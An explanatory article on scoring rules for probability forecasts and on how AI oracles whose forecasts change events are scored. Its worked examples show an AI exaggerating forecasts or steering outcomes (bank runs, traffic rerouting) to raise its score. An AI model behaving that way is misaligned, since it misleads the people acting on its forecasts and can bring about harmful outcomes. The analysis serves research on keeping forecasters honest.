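# Scoring AI forecasters against each other: when relative scores keep forecasts honest

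## What is an honest forecast, and how can a score reward one?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. A forecaster states a probability, say 70% for rain tomorrow, and the formula later computes a score from that probability and whether it rained. Since about 1950, meteorologists, statisticians and economists have used such rules to rank forecasters and to work out how to pay them. Developers now use them on AI systems too, which raises a problem that weather forecasters could ignore. A forecast from a widely trusted AI can change the event it is about, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may also gain by making events easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to score several forecasters against each other, so that none of them gains merely because events became easier to predict. Whether this works depends on how scoring rules behave.

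### Grading a probability

It is hard to call a single probability forecast right or wrong. A forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance on a day that stayed dry may have had the odds exactly right. The obvious way to grade a forecast, by its distance from the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70% expects a gap of 0.3 with probability 0.7 and a gap of 0.7 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.42. If the same person reports 100%, the average gap falls to 0.30.

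This kind of thing worried Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading systems tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the grade than to work out the weather. Brier's solution was to square the gap. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score of a report p is

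−(p − x)²,

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% earns −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it stays dry. A perfect forecast earns 0 and the worst possible one −1.

The minus sign makes higher scores better. Brier left it out and added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his original score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Both sign conventions are still in use, and the choice between them makes no substantive difference. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature treats scores as losses to minimise, while in the most influential modern treatment, forecasters maximise them.

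The other standard rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 70% for rain scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if it rains, and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it does not. The forecasting platform Metaculus builds all its scores on this rule, and its help page, *Scores FAQ*, illustrates it with a die. A forecaster who gives a six its true chance, about 17%, averages −0.45 over the six faces, while one who says 5% averages −0.54 and one who says 30% averages about −0.5. The log score penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the log score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss,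 which developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

### Why a forecaster who believes 70% should say 70%

Take the Brier score and a forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7. If the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

−0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p².

The derivative of the expected score with respect to p is 1.4(1 − p) − 0.6p, which simplifies to 1.4 − 2p. This is zero only at p = 0.7, which is a maximum because the second derivative is −2. So the forecaster does best, on average, by saying 70%.

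The same calculation works for any belief q. Multiplying out the expected score and rearranging gives

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The first term is the expected loss from misreporting. It is zero when p equals q and grows with the square of the distance between them. A forecaster who believes 70% loses 0.04 on average by saying 90%, and 0.09 by saying 100%. The second term, −0.21 in the rain example, is an honest forecaster's expected score. It depends only on how uncertain the event is, so changing the forecast can't improve it.

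Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. If S(p, q) is the expected score of report p when outcomes follow the probabilities q, the rule is strictly proper when S(q, q) is greater than S(p, q) for every p other than q, so the true belief is the only best report. A rule is merely proper if no report can beat the true belief but some may tie with it, as happens when a rule gives every report the same score. The distance rule from the weather office fails even this weaker test. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, and so are infinitely many others, since any strictly convex function yields one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least to I. J. Good in 1952.

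Oesterheld and colleagues assume that we can ascribe explicit beliefs to an AI model, and they count its reports as honest when they match those beliefs. The mathematics requires no more than that, but it does not show whether any given system satisfies the assumption.

### The assumption that forecasts change nothing

The derivation above held q fixed while p varied, which assumes that the forecast doesn't change the chance of rain. The computer scientist John McCarthy included this condition in a list of assumptions in his 1956 paper on paying for information. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever asks for the forecast and acts on it.

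McCarthy's own example shows how much the condition matters. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik recalling the paper, McCarthy (1981) described a client who pays a weatherman according to the stated probabilities and the weather that follows. The client wants the weatherman to report his actual subjective probabilities and to carry out whatever experiments the client would have chosen to pay for. The solution turned out to be equivalent to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. Owning the business gives the weatherman a large stake in whether it rains, but this is harmless because he cannot make it rain.

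An ordinary proper score also gives the forecaster a smaller stake of the same kind in the outcome. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain scores −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it does not, and so is 0.4 better off with rain. This matters little for weather, because the forecaster can't influence it.

This matters more for an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions and does not act on the world to pursue its own goals. Researchers have proposed oracles as a safer way to use very capable AI, because the system only makes predictions and people decide what to do. A strictly proper scoring rule seems like the natural training objective for an oracle, but a good oracle's answers would be worth acting on, and McCarthy's assumption fails when people do so.

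AI forecasters are now good enough that people want to act on their predictions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, though specialists still thought them weaker than top human forecasters on conditional questions, which ask what happens if a given thing is done. In the summer 2026 round of a Metaculus tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap is far too small to be statistically significant, and two years earlier it was 11.3 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark, though its human comparison extrapolates from forecasts collected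 in 2024.

### Forecasts that change the event

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of what it forecasts. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a traffic forecast, where drivers who are told to expect a jam take other roads. Oesterheld and colleagues model this with an influence function f, so that if the forecaster reports p, the true probability becomes f(p). They assume that the forecaster knows f and the principal does not, which is a natural assumption for an oracle that understands its readers better than they understand it.

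When a forecast changes the probability it is meant to predict, it is not obvious what would make it accurate. The usual answer is a fixed point, a report p for which f(p) = p. Such a forecast is still correct after people have read it and reacted.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a bank run. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and depositors take the figure into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a report of p is

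f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Any other forecast is wrong by the time people have read it. Publishing 30% calms some depositors, and the true probability becomes 24.6%. Publishing 80% alarms them, and it becomes 82.1%. The 60% forecast is accurate but unstable, because the true probability is below the published one between 10% and 60% and above it between 60% and 90%. A newspaper that kept revising its forecast to match its readers' latest reaction would move from 59% down to 10%, or from 61% up to 90%.

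In other cases no accurate forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylised epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability zero, and a forecast of one half or below makes it one. No forecast is accurate because the true probability jumps at one half. If f, the function from the published forecast to the resulting true probability, is continuous, then at least one accurate forecast (a fixed point of f) exists, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. There is exactly one if any change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change.

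### Accuracy and influence

People who put questions to an oracle may want its reports to be accurate, and they may also want it not to choose those reports for their effect on the world. In the bank run example, an oracle can meet one of these goals without meeting the other.

Suppose the AI publishes 90% and the probability of a run is then 90%. The report is honest by any test that compares forecasts with outcomes. If this happened at a hundred banks, about ninety would suffer runs, and an auditor would find the forecasts well calibrated. But the AI could have published 10% with equal accuracy, and about ten banks would have suffered runs. Accuracy therefore does not determine which of the two forecasts the AI publishes. If the score does, the scoring rule in effect decides whether about ten banks suffer runs or about ninety.

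A forecaster can also go wrong by ignoring its effect on readers. Suppose it reports the probability that a run would have had if the newspaper had printed nothing, say 30%. It is not trying to steer anyone, but its forecast is wrong, because publishing 30% lowers the true probability to 24.6%.

Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can conclude nothing useful from a report p if the gap between p and f(p) can be large. They acknowledge that this standard leaves out the oracle's influence on the world. Ideally, they write, a superhuman oracle would not think about how to influence the world at all; failing that, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. If a system reliably reported fixed points, its users might ask it only questions that have a single, desirable fixed point. Accuracy alone would then be useful, but the users would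 need to know a good deal about f, and the model assumes they don't. Many proposed mechanisms for keeping oracles honest guarantee either accuracy or acceptable influence, but not both.

### Absolute and relative scores

The Brier and log scores are absolute scores because they depend only on a forecaster's report and the outcome. A relative score compares a forecaster's result with that of a baseline or of rivals on the same outcome.

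The original reason for comparing forecasters was fairness. Brier's paper lists ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. With the minus sign, and counting only the gap for rain, the forecasts average −0.095. In a drier place, where it rains one day in ten, someone with no skill who says 10% every day can expect −0.09, which is slightly better. The absolute score mixes the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the weather, a problem that Gneiting and Raftery also raise. Atmospheric scientists address this with skill scores, which measure a forecaster against a reference such as the local historical average. On Brier's ten occasions, a constant forecast of 30% would have averaged −0.21, so the actual forecasts beat that reference by 0.115. The forecaster in the dry place gives the same forecast as the reference and so does no better.

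The same subtraction is attractive for an oracle for a different reason: it may remove the reward for making an event more predictable. If one forecaster does this, its rival will presumably find the event easier to predict too, so both scores rise and the gain may disappear when one is subtracted from the other. In zero-sum scoring, for instance, each forecaster receives its own proper score minus the average of the others' scores.

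But comparing forecasters can also remove the incentive for honesty that an absolute score would have provided. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a benchmark full of questions about US politics in 2025. AI systems have to answer them in 2023, when the presidential election looks like a coin toss. A system that picks one winner and answers every question as if that candidate had won will do terribly half the time and extremely well the other half, so it is much more likely to come first than a system that reports its real uncertainty. Even if a strictly proper rule grades each answer, a prize for first place rewards this gamble because the prize is itself a relative score.

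## Why does an absolute score pay an AI to make the world more predictable?

A forecaster can raise an absolute score by forecasting an event better or by forecasting an easier event. An AI whose forecasts influence events can, within limits, make those events easier to forecast. Every strictly proper scoring rule gives it a reason to do so, because the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the event's probability.

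### Every report is a straight line

Under the Brier score, a report of 70% for rain scores −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected score is −0.49 + 0.4q, which is a straight line when plotted against q. Every other report also has its own straight line, such as −0.04 − 0.6q for a report of 20%.

If we draw all these lines on one graph, the highest line at each value of q is the one for the forecaster who reports q, because the rule is proper. The upper edge of the lines is therefore G(q), the expected score of an honest forecaster. For the Brier score, G(q) is −q(1 − q), a curve that falls from 0 at q = 0 and q = 1 to −0.25 at q = 0.5. The line for the 70% report touches this curve at q = 0.7, where both equal −0.21, and lies below it everywhere else.

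Every proper rule has this structure, and one formula captures it:

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p) · (q − p).

Here g(p) is the slope of the line that touches G at p. Where G is smooth, g is its derivative. At a corner, several lines touch the curve without crossing it, and g is the slope of any one of them, called a subgradient. For the Brier score, g(p) is 2p − 1, or 0.4 at a report of 70%. The slope is also the gap between the forecaster's two possible scores, so it measures the forecaster's stake in the event. With more than two outcomes, p, q and g(p) become lists of numbers and the lines become planes, but the formula stays the same.

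The theorem is that a scoring rule is proper exactly when it has this form for some convex G, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (has no straight stretches). McCarthy stated a version for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known treatment in 1971. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result. Savage had called his own formula "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous version that covers almost any kind of outcome, subject to a technical condition on infinite scores.

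If G is convex and the expected score of each report p is the tangent to G at p, then S(p, q) is at most G(q), because a convex curve never falls below its tangents. No report therefore beats the honest one. Conversely, suppose S is proper. The expected score of each report is a straight line in q, because it weights fixed scores by their probabilities. G is the highest of these lines at every point, and the maximum of any collection of straight lines is convex, so G is convex. The line for p meets G at q = p and never rises above it, so it is a tangent. Strict propriety also requires that G have no straight stretches, because a single line would touch G along the whole stretch and several reports would tie for best.

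### Two ways to earn points

The divergence D(q, p) is the score a forecaster loses by reporting p when the truth is q. On the graph it is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent at p. Since D(q, p) equals G(q) − S(p, q) by definition, rearranging gives

S(p, q) = G(q) − D(q, p).

For the Brier score, this is the split into −q(1 − q) and the squared gap between q and p. For the log score, G(q) is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is the negative of Shannon entropy. Shannon entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, so under the log score a more predictable event is one with lower entropy.

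With q fixed, the forecaster can only work on D. But if reporting p makes the true probability f(p), the expected score becomes

G(f(p)) − D(f(p), p),

and both parts move with the report. D still rewards accuracy. G rewards the outcome distribution itself, whatever the forecaster said about it.

G is convex, so its highest point on any range is at one of the ends. Suppose an AI could set the chance of some event anywhere between 30% and 60% and forecast it perfectly. Its expected Brier score would be −0.21 at 30%, −0.24 at 60%, and lowest at 50%, so it would choose 30% whether or not the event is a good thing.

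In the bank run example, the accurate forecasts were 10%, 60% and 90%, which score −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09. An AI that chose the highest-scoring accurate forecast would never publish 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, including the Brier score, a fixed point that lies between other fixed points scores worse than at least one of them. The 10% and 90% forecasts score equally under both the Brier and log rules, because both rules treat "run" and "no run" symmetrically. Some small asymmetry elsewhere would therefore determine which of the two the AI publishes, and so how many banks fail.

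A forecaster can also improve its score by changing which outcome it is scored on. Boeken and colleagues imagine a highway, Route A, where jams are hard to predict. A forecaster may gain by falsely predicting a terrible jam there, so that everyone takes Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecaster then earns a good score for Route B, and nobody finds out that the Route A forecast was wrong.

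### Why no rule has a flat curve

A rule that gave an honest forecaster the same expected score for every event would remove the incentive to make events easier to predict, but it would also remove the incentive to be honest. Such a rule requires a flat G, whose slope is zero everywhere. By the representation theorem, S(p, q) is then the same constant for every report, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

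Every strictly proper scoring rule has this curvature, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) show in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether the chance of rain is 30% or 70%. A forecaster who can't see the coin does best to say 50% and expects a score of −0.25. One who has seen it says 30% or 70% and expects −0.21. A strictly proper rule must favour the informed forecaster, because no single report can be the best one for both cases. G, the expected score of an honest forecast, is therefore lower at the midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, which makes it convex. If G had no curvature, learning how the coin landed would not raise the expected score. But a forecaster gains the same 0.04 by placing the coin by hand as by looking at it, so the rule also rewards making the world more predictable.

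A principal might instead add a payment that depends only on the outcome, such as a fine whenever the event happens. This keeps the rule strictly proper and leaves D unchanged, and Waghmare and Ziegel treat the two rules as equivalent. When forecasts can change events, though, the payment can affect which accurate forecast earns more. A payment of a if the event happens adds the straight line aq to G, which tilts the curve without changing its curvature. (Subtracting the score of a fixed reference forecast has the same effect.) With a bonus of 0.1 for a bank run, the accurate 90% forecast earns 0 and the accurate 10% forecast earns −0.08. With a fine of 0.1, they earn −0.18 and −0.10. A principal who knows whether a high or low probability is better can use a tilt to favour it, but no tilt makes an AI indifferent to where the probability ends up.

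No formula can score a forecaster on −D alone from a single forecast and a single outcome, because the expected value of any such formula is a straight line in q, whereas −(q − p)² is curved in q. Boeken and colleagues get around this by letting the principal see several outcomes that follow the same forecast. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency overstates D on average, because the frequency is noisy, but the principal can estimate the excess from the same outcomes and subtract it. Two outcomes are enough for an unbiased estimate of D. This could work for a hundred similar banks with the same published forecast, but not for a single election.

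### An event with a fixed point of 60%

Suppose an AI forecasts an event for which the only accurate forecast is 60%. For each percentage point by which the AI raises its report, the true chance rises by 0.3 points:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6).

The forecast has a mild influence here: if the AI exaggerates, readers' reactions move the event's probability toward the forecast by less than a third of the exaggeration. The AI knows f and earns a Brier score. The losses below are expected scores with the minus sign removed.

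| Report | True chance | Loss from uncertainty, q(1 − q) | Loss from inaccuracy, (q − p)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 65% | 61.5% | 0.2368 | 0.0012 | 0.2380 |
| 67.5% | 62.25% | 0.2350 | 0.0028 | 0.2378 |
| 70% | 63% | 0.2331 | 0.0049 | 0.2380 |
| 75% | 64.5% | 0.2290 | 0.0110 | 0.2400 |
| 100% | 72% | 0.2016 | 0.0784 | 0.2800 |

The best report is 67.5%, because the derivative of the expected score −f(1 − f) − (f − p)² with respect to p is 0.54 − 0.8p, which is zero at p = 0.675 and falls as p rises. With that report, the true chance becomes 62.25%, so the AI overstates it by 5.25 points. Its expected loss is about 0.2378 instead of 0.24.

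That reduces the expected penalty by less than 1%, and a training process with noisy scores might be slow to find it. But even a very small exaggeration improves the expected score. Raising the forecast from 60% to 61% adds only 0.00005 to the penalty for inaccuracy, because that penalty grows with the square of the error and so is tiny for small errors. The same step raises the true chance by 0.3 percentage points, which cuts the penalty for uncertainty by 0.0006, about twelve times as much. Some small exaggeration will improve the score whenever the forecaster has a stake in the outcome and some influence over it.

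The general condition for a best report strictly between 0% and 100% is

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p) / g′(p).

The left side is the inaccuracy. The right side contains the strength of the influence, f′(p), the forecaster's stake, g(p), and the curvature of G, g′(p), which determines how quickly the penalty for errors grows. For the Brier score, the ratio g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5, so the AI exaggerates away from 50%, and does so more the further its report is from 50%. With the log score in the same example, the best report is about 66.6% and the true chance is about 62%, which is only slightly more accurate than with the Brier score.

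A tilt can repair this particular case. When the AI reports 60%, it scores 0.2 more if the event happens than if it doesn't, and a penalty of 0.2 whenever the event happens exactly cancels that difference. The best report is then 60%. But to set the penalty, the principal must already know that the fixed point is 60%, and so doesn't need the AI's forecast.

The Brier score does much worse when the report has a stronger influence on the outcome. If the true chance moves by more than half a point for each point the report moves, the gain from predictability grows faster than the penalty for error, and the AI does best by reporting 0% or 100%. With a fixed point of 60% and an influence of 0.6, the AI reports 100% when the true chance is 84%. The fine of 0.2 also fails here, because 60% is the worst possible report once the fine is applied.

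### How far do the best reports stray?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the same problem can arise for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point at which every outcome has some chance of happening. They construct an influence function f that has this as its only fixed point, and under which any change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the true probabilities. Some inaccurate report still scores higher than the fixed point. They make f(p) almost equal to p. If f(p) equalled p for every p, all reports would be accurate and the AI would pick one with a higher G than the chosen point. Changing f very slightly makes that report slightly wrong, but the loss is too small to cancel the gain.

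They also show that such cases are typical. For a yes-or-no event, a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% can be the best report only if the influence f′(p) or the stake g(p) is exactly zero there. If f is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, in which no exact combination of value and slope has a positive probability, the chance of this is zero. The result holds for any number of outcomes. It leaves out the most common case, a forecast that nobody reacts to, where f′ is zero everywhere and honesty is best. It also counts an error of a millionth of a point as a failure, so the size of the errors matters more than how often they occur.

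The paper gives an upper bound on the inaccuracy of the best report. Let L be the largest number of points the true probability can move for each point the report moves. For a yes-or-no event and a smooth f, the inaccuracy is at most L times the largest value of |g(p)/g′(p)|. This bound is 50 points times L under the Brier score and about 22 points times L under the log score. With the example's influence of 0.3, the limits are 15 points and just under 7. The error can reach the Brier limit. If the fixed point is about 78.6% and the influence is 0.3, the best report is 100% and the true chance is 85%, a gap of 15 points. In the paper's simulations with straight-line influence functions, the bounds are exact for both scores up to an influence of 0.5.

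The log score's advantage comes from how it treats certainty. No forecaster will say 100% if there is any chance of a score of minus infinity, and G curves very sharply near 0% and 100%. But measuring errors in percentage points makes the log score look better than it is, because a small gap in points near 0% or 100% can be a large gap in odds. In the simulations, the log score's errors in log odds remain high for extreme events.

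The bank run example shows what happens when there are several fixed points. An AI that maximises its expected Brier score publishes 100% instead of an accurate 90%. This makes the true probability of a run 94.6% and raises the expected score from −0.09 to −0.054. The best report at the low end is about 3%, with an expected score of −0.078. The log score also favours the high end, where the best report is about 97% and makes the true probability about 94%. This result follows from small asymmetries in how depositors react, not from anyone's choice.

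An AI can steer the outcome a long way even when the inaccuracy of its report is bounded. If L is below 1, there is a single fixed point, and the highest-scoring report lies no further from it than the bound on inaccuracy divided by 1 − L. This limit becomes useless as L approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no tighter limit is possible. In their illustration, the true probability is 2.4% if the AI reports 0%, rises by 0.97 points for each point of the report, and levels off at 80%. The only accurate forecast is 80%, but under the Brier score the AI reports 0%. That report is wrong by 2.4 points and leaves the true probability almost 78 points below the accurate forecast.

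The same researchers also simulated forecasts with more outcomes, using five. They drew 1,000 random linear influence functions, found the report with the best Brier score for each, and dropped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average inaccuracy was 0.100 and the average distance from the fixed point was 0.152, both measured as straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount gives an inaccuracy of about 0.1. A quarter of the runs had an inaccuracy above 0.138.

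The AI's forecast has a strong influence in these simulations. For each outcome the AI could declare certain, the true distribution is a separate random draw. Few real forecasts have that kind of power, so the averages are a poor guide to how inaccurate an actual oracle would be, but the correlations are more informative. Inaccuracy correlated with the strength of the influence (0.31) and with the distance of the fixed point from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41). This fits the formula for the best report, because under the Brier score the forecaster's stake grows with that distance.

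All these results assume that the AI considers its own influence on the outcome when it chooses a report. Training that holds the outcome distribution fixed while it adjusts the forecast would not reward the exaggeration.

### Exponential rules for two outcomes

Inaccuracy depends on the scoring rule only through the ratio of stake to curvature, g(p)/g′(p). Multiplying all scores by ten changes nothing, because both parts of the ratio grow equally. A better rule needs a curve whose slope changes very fast compared with the slope itself, and the exponential function has this property everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues propose rules of the form

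G(p) = e^(Kp) / K,

where K is a number that the principal chooses. The slope is e^(Kp) and the curvature is K times the slope, so the ratio is 1/K at every p, and the inaccuracy of the best report is at most L/K. The principal still needs an upper limit on the AI's influence but doesn't need to know f. In the 60% example, setting K to 30 brings the best report down to 61.4%, and the true chance is then 60.4%. With K at 300, the error is a tenth of a point.

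The drawback of an exponential rule is that accuracy matters far more for some forecasts than for others. The penalty for an error of a given size grows in proportion to e^(Kq), where q is the true probability. With K at 30, the penalty is about 150 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and more than three million times as large at 75% as at 25%. With K at 300, the factor between one half and two thirds has 22 digits. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, an AI that trains on such a rule may become much worse at forecasting probabilities near one half than near two thirds, and nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another.

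For every rule with a strong enough guarantee, the largest penalty provably exceeds the smallest by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The principal doesn't know where the fixed point is, so the rule has to work wherever it might be. At each possible location, the stake must grow by at least some minimum proportion over a short interval to keep the best report close to the truth. These increases compound, which makes the factor exponential.

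How much this matters depends on the accuracy required. With an influence of 0.3, the paper's formula for the minimum unevenness places no constraint on the penalties if the principal accepts errors of one point. If the principal wants errors below a tenth of a point, the formula implies that some penalties must be more than ten billion times larger than others. So a rule with less uneven penalties than the exponential rule might achieve moderate accuracy, but near-perfect accuracy requires extremely uneven penalties.

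Even a perfectly accurate exponential rule leaves the AI with a preference about the event. G(p) rises as p goes from 0% to 100%, so the AI always favours the fixed point at which the event is most likely, which is 90% in the bank run example. The principal can reverse the rule so that G falls instead, and with K large enough the AI will publish something very close to 10%. The principal only needs to know that runs are bad to do this, which is much less than knowing f. But when it isn't clear which outcome is better, the choice of rule still determines which one the AI favours.

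### Three or more outcomes

With two outcomes, a probability can only go up or down, and the exponential rule makes G curve sharply in that one direction. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Honest forecasters whose forecasts lie on the same contour line of this surface expect the same score. A forecaster can misreport by moving across the contour lines or along one of them.

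The rule fails because of sideways errors. Suppose the AI moves its report a little way along a contour, and readers react in a way that moves the true distribution uphill. In a race between three candidates, for instance, overstating B's chances and understating C's might drive voters to A, the front-runner. The AI's expected score is the height, at the true distribution, of the plane that touches the surface at the false report. This plane is almost level along the contour, so the sideways error barely lowers the expected score. The plane rises steeply uphill, so the AI gains when the true distribution moves that way. Making the bowl steeper only increases the gain.

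A designer can't make every short sideways step lose a lot of score by bending the contours sharply, because a contour with a sharp corner in one place must be straighter somewhere else. Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a proof by drawing a circle in the middle of the triangle and finding the point on it where G is highest. The contour through that point has to go around the whole circle, so near that point it can't turn much faster than the circle does. They then construct an influence function that exploits this stretch of contour. Every strictly convex G has such a stretch, so the construction works against every strictly proper rule. For any given limit on the AI's influence, there is therefore a minimum error that no rule can guarantee to avoid, and when the influence is small, this minimum is at least proportional to it.

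This rules out arbitrarily good accuracy, but not necessarily accuracy good enough in practice. The construction gives a minimum error of only about 1.3% of L when L is small. For an influence of 0.1, that is roughly a tenth of a percentage point, far below the Brier score's typical errors in the five-outcome simulations, so the theorem leaves much room for better rules. The theorem also assumes that the principal knows nothing about f except a limit on its strength. A principal who knew more could choose a rule suited to f. Any such rule would still have a strictly convex G, so an AI choosing between several accurate forecasts would still favour the extreme ones.

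## Which ways of comparing forecasters keep honesty the best policy?

A principal can compare a forecaster with a rival by subtracting the rival's score, dividing by it, or giving a prize to whoever scores higher. Even if all three methods start from the same strictly proper rule, only subtraction reliably keeps honesty the best policy, and only if the forecaster can't influence the event.

### Subtracting the rival's score

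Suppose a rival, or a mechanical baseline such as a historical average, forecasts r, and the forecaster reports p. The forecaster's relative score is S(p, x) − S(r, x). If the true probability is q, each expected score is G(q) minus a divergence, so the expected difference is

[G(q) − D(q, p)] − [G(q) − D(q, r)] = D(q, r) − D(q, p).

Subtracting the rival's score cancels G(q), the term that rewards predictable events. If the forecaster can't affect the event, D(q, r) is fixed, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = q, which makes D(q, p) zero. Under the Brier score, the expected difference is (q − r)² − (q − p)². A forecaster who believes 70% and whose rival says 50% expects to gain 0.04 by reporting 70% and nothing by reporting 90%.

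In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) build on a zero-sum scoring rule by Kilgour and Gerchak and prove that honesty is best whatever the forecaster believes about the rivals' information, even if the rivals are better informed. The rivals may do well in one outcome and badly in another, but the forecaster's report cannot change their scores.

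The cancellation helps less when forecasts can change events. If the event's probability is q and the rival forecasts r, an honest forecaster's expected relative score is D(q, r), which is zero when q equals r and grows as q moves away from r in either direction. The forecaster therefore gains by pushing the event's probability away from the rival's forecast. If r is fixed in advance, subtracting the rival's score only subtracts a linear function of q from G, so the incentive to influence the event remains, but the point where it vanishes moves to r.

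A historical baseline can make matters worse. In the bank run example, the absolute Brier score gives accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% the same average score. If the principal subtracts the score of a 2% baseline, the past rate of runs at similar banks, an accurate forecast of 10% earns 0.0064 on average, while an accurate forecast of 90% earns 0.7744. The baseline scores poorly when something unusual happens, so a forecaster who can cause unusual events looks skilful.

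The baseline also affects how much an AI exaggerates. In the earlier example, 60% is the only accurate forecast, and the true chance rises by 0.3 percentage points for each point the AI adds to its forecast. Under the Brier score, the AI's best forecast is on the opposite side of 60% from the baseline, and three quarters as far from 60% as the baseline is.

| Baseline | Best report | True chance |
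|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 69% |
| 40% | 75% | 64.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 62.25% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 45% | 55.5% |

The 50% row matches the result for the absolute Brier score because a 50% forecast scores −0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting its score adds 0.25 to every result, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The absolute Brier score is therefore, up to a constant, a relative score against a rival who always says 50%. Similarly, the log score is, up to a constant, a relative score against a uniform forecast, which gives each of n outcomes the probability 1/n and always scores −ln n. Switching from an absolute score to a relative one with a fixed baseline therefore changes which fixed rival the forecaster is compared with.

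The forecaster is indifferent to the outcome only if the rival's forecast moves with the event's probability. Suppose r always equals the true probability after the forecaster's report has had its effect. D(q, r) is then zero whatever that probability is, and the expected relative score is −D(f(p), p), which is zero for every accurate report and negative for every inaccurate one. (Under the Brier score, a rival who was always wrong by the same number of percentage points would work equally well, because D(q, r) would still be constant.) In the bank run example, a rival who has read the AI's forecast of 90% and understands how depositors will react to it will also say 90%. The AI then has no incentive to publish 90% rather than 10%, or the reverse.

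If there are several rivals and the principal subtracts their average Brier score, the forecaster gains by pushing the event away from their average forecast. This is because the average squared gap between q and the rivals' forecasts equals the squared gap between q and their mean, plus a term for how spread out they are, which doesn't depend on q. (Some wagering mechanisms weight the average by how much each forecaster has staked.)

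The forecaster's stake in the event is how much better it scores if the event happens than if it doesn't, and this depends on how much it disagrees with its rivals. With one rival and the Brier score, the stake is 2(p − r), where p is the forecaster's report and r is the rival's. A report of 65% against a rival's 60% gives a stake of 0.1, and the stake is zero if the two agree. Under an absolute Brier score, the same 65% report has a stake of 0.3. So a well-informed rival reduces the incentive to influence the event even if the rival's forecast isn't perfect.

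### Dividing by the baseline's score

Meteorologists often report skill as a fraction. The forecaster's improvement over the baseline is divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have achieved. For the Brier score this is

1 − B/B_ref,

where B is the forecaster's average squared gap and B_ref is the baseline's. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who does no better than the baseline gets 0.

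This division can badly distort a single forecast. Suppose the baseline is 20% and the forecaster believes 50%. The baseline's squared gap is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. A report of p therefore earns 1 − (1 − p)²/0.64 if the event happens and 1 − p²/0.04 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

0.5(1 − p)²/0.64 + 0.5p²/0.04,

which is lowest when p/(1 − p) = 0.04/0.64 = 1/16. The best report is 1/17, or about 5.9%. It has an expected skill score of 0.26, while the honest report of 50% has −2.32.

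With a 20% baseline, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely does best by reporting 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the baseline's penalty is small, and dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the forecaster's report. In general, the odds of the best report are the odds the forecaster believes multiplied by the square of the baseline's odds.

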